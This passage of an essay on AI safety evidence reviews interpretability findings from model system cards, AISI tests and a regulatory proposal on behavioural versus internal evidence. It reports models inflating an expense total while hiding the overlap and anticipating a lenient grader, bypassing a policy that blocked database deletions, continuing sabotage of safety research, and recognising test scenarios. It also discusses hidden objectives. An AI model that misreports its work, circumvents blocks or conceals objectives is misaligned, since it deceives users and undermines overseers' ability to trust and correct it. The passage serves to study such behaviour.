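
Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or it may detect misuse partly from a request's resemblance to a test, in which case the same representation would also protect it in real use. thezvi says it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. A first step would be to measure whether the representation is as active on real attempts at misuse as on test prompts. Suppressing random directions by the same amount would also show how much of the change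 came from disturbing the model in general.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activations represented these actions as transgressive at the time. If the model already represents an action as forbidden, teaching it the rule again is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a broader search. A "natural language autoencoder" translated the activations at each token into short descriptions. An investigator based on Claude then looked for descriptions that conflicted with the model's written reasoning or contained something missing from it.

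In one case, the model found while checking expenses that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. Its written reasoning included a plan to add both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report included the doubled total but didn't mention the overlap. In another case, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows from a database. Just before it used a workaround, its activations appeared to represent the user's approval, which the user had never given.

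These cases would have been hard to explain from the written reasoning alone. But the investigator worked on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model rather than the released one. The search therefore can't show how common such mismatches are, and it would miss a problem in a transcript that looked harmless. Running the same search on a random sample of unflagged transcripts would be more informative for a safety claim. The descriptions also come from a trained model, which could produce a plausible sentence that the activations don't support. Changing the relevant activations and checking whether the model acts differently would be stronger evidence.

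Anthropic rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by Opus 5 as very low. It bases this mainly on comparisons with earlier models, behavioural tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and measurements of the model's ability to evade oversight. It reports the search through internal activations in a separate section on whether the behavioural assessment is reliable. The product also uses internal features directly, in a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber requests and passes suspicious conversations to a second model.

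The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested an early version of Opus 5, was more cautious. In one test, it gave the model the beginning of a transcript in which the model was already sabotaging safety research. The model actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples were independent, the true rate on that test would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But when given pairs and asked to tell the test scenario from real use, the model was right 95% of the time. AISI concluded it could not be confident that good results would carry over to deployment, because the model might recognise a test and act on this without mentioning it.

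*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, adds that the evaluators are largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the search through Opus 5's activations, where Claude investigated the transcripts and grouped the findings before people reviewed them.

### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims

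Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI regulation now calls for evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and concluded that many depend on ways of verifying a model that independent evaluators don't have. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, human overseers should be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but the article doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation must be. A developer could supply attribution maps, which have all the weaknesses of single-prediction explanations.

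Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that behavioural tests can't establish that something is absent, as in the claim "this model has no hidden objective". A model that conceals an objective throughout testing gives the same results as a model without one. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish them, just as more samples with x₄ at +1 or −1 can't reveal the extra term in q. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

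The argument is sound if concealment is perfect, but real concealment may be imperfect. In AuditBench, varied prompts exposed the hidden behaviour in more than half of all audits, even though the models were trained not to confess. For hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu rate behavioural evidence as the weakest kind and probes as the strongest. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that ranking, though it did not test probes of this type.

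The same argument applies to internal evidence. If a probe fails to detect a model's hidden objective, it gives the same reading as it would for a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if these rates held in deployment and one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would produce about 10,000 false alarms and fewer than 100 real detections. More importantly, the rates were measured on deception that researchers already knew how to produce and label. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. They consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be the risk of replacing one weak form of assurance with another.

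Their proposal is a voluntary trial in which a developer backs a specific claim with several kinds of internal evidence:

1. A probe must detect the relevant property with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples that the developer has not seen.
2. Disabling the components that supposedly produce the behaviour must change it by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the training strengthened the internal pattern.

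An independent evaluator would repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the analysis failed. Requiring different methods to agree is better than relying on one. But the trial covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons". It excludes open-ended claims like the one that motivates the argument, that the model has no hidden objectives.

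Supporters of behavioural testing can reply that no single piece of evidence has to establish the whole claim. Safety engineers use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists evidence about a model's internal mechanisms as one of several categories, alongside testing and records from real-world operation. Seth and Sankarapu also favour safety cases, but object to the comparison with aviation and medicine because physics and chemistry limit how systems in those fields can fail, while nothing comparable limits a general-purpose language model.

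A safety case for q with the extra term can work without a list of important features. An input check rejects any value outside −1 to 1. The interval calculation proves that the output cannot exceed 1 within this range when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. A record of the weights confirms that the deployed function is the one engineers analysed. FEARL follows much the same pattern.

If the network is too large for the calculation, the argument has to rely on testing, and features become more useful. If an analysis identifies x₂ and x₃ as inputs that matter, testers can try every combination of them, which would expose f. A monitor can reject unfamiliar inputs. For language models, internal evidence can also help show whether behaviour in tests is representative, which the tests alone can't establish. The experiment on Opus 4.6 is a first step, although its result has two plausible explanations.

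An extension of AuditBench could measure how much weight to give evidence from a model's internals. It would mix clean models with altered ones and ask auditors to estimate the probability that each model has a hidden behaviour, with and without access to its activations. If access made the estimates more accurate, especially for the clean models, regulators would have an empirical reason to accept internal evidence in a safety case.
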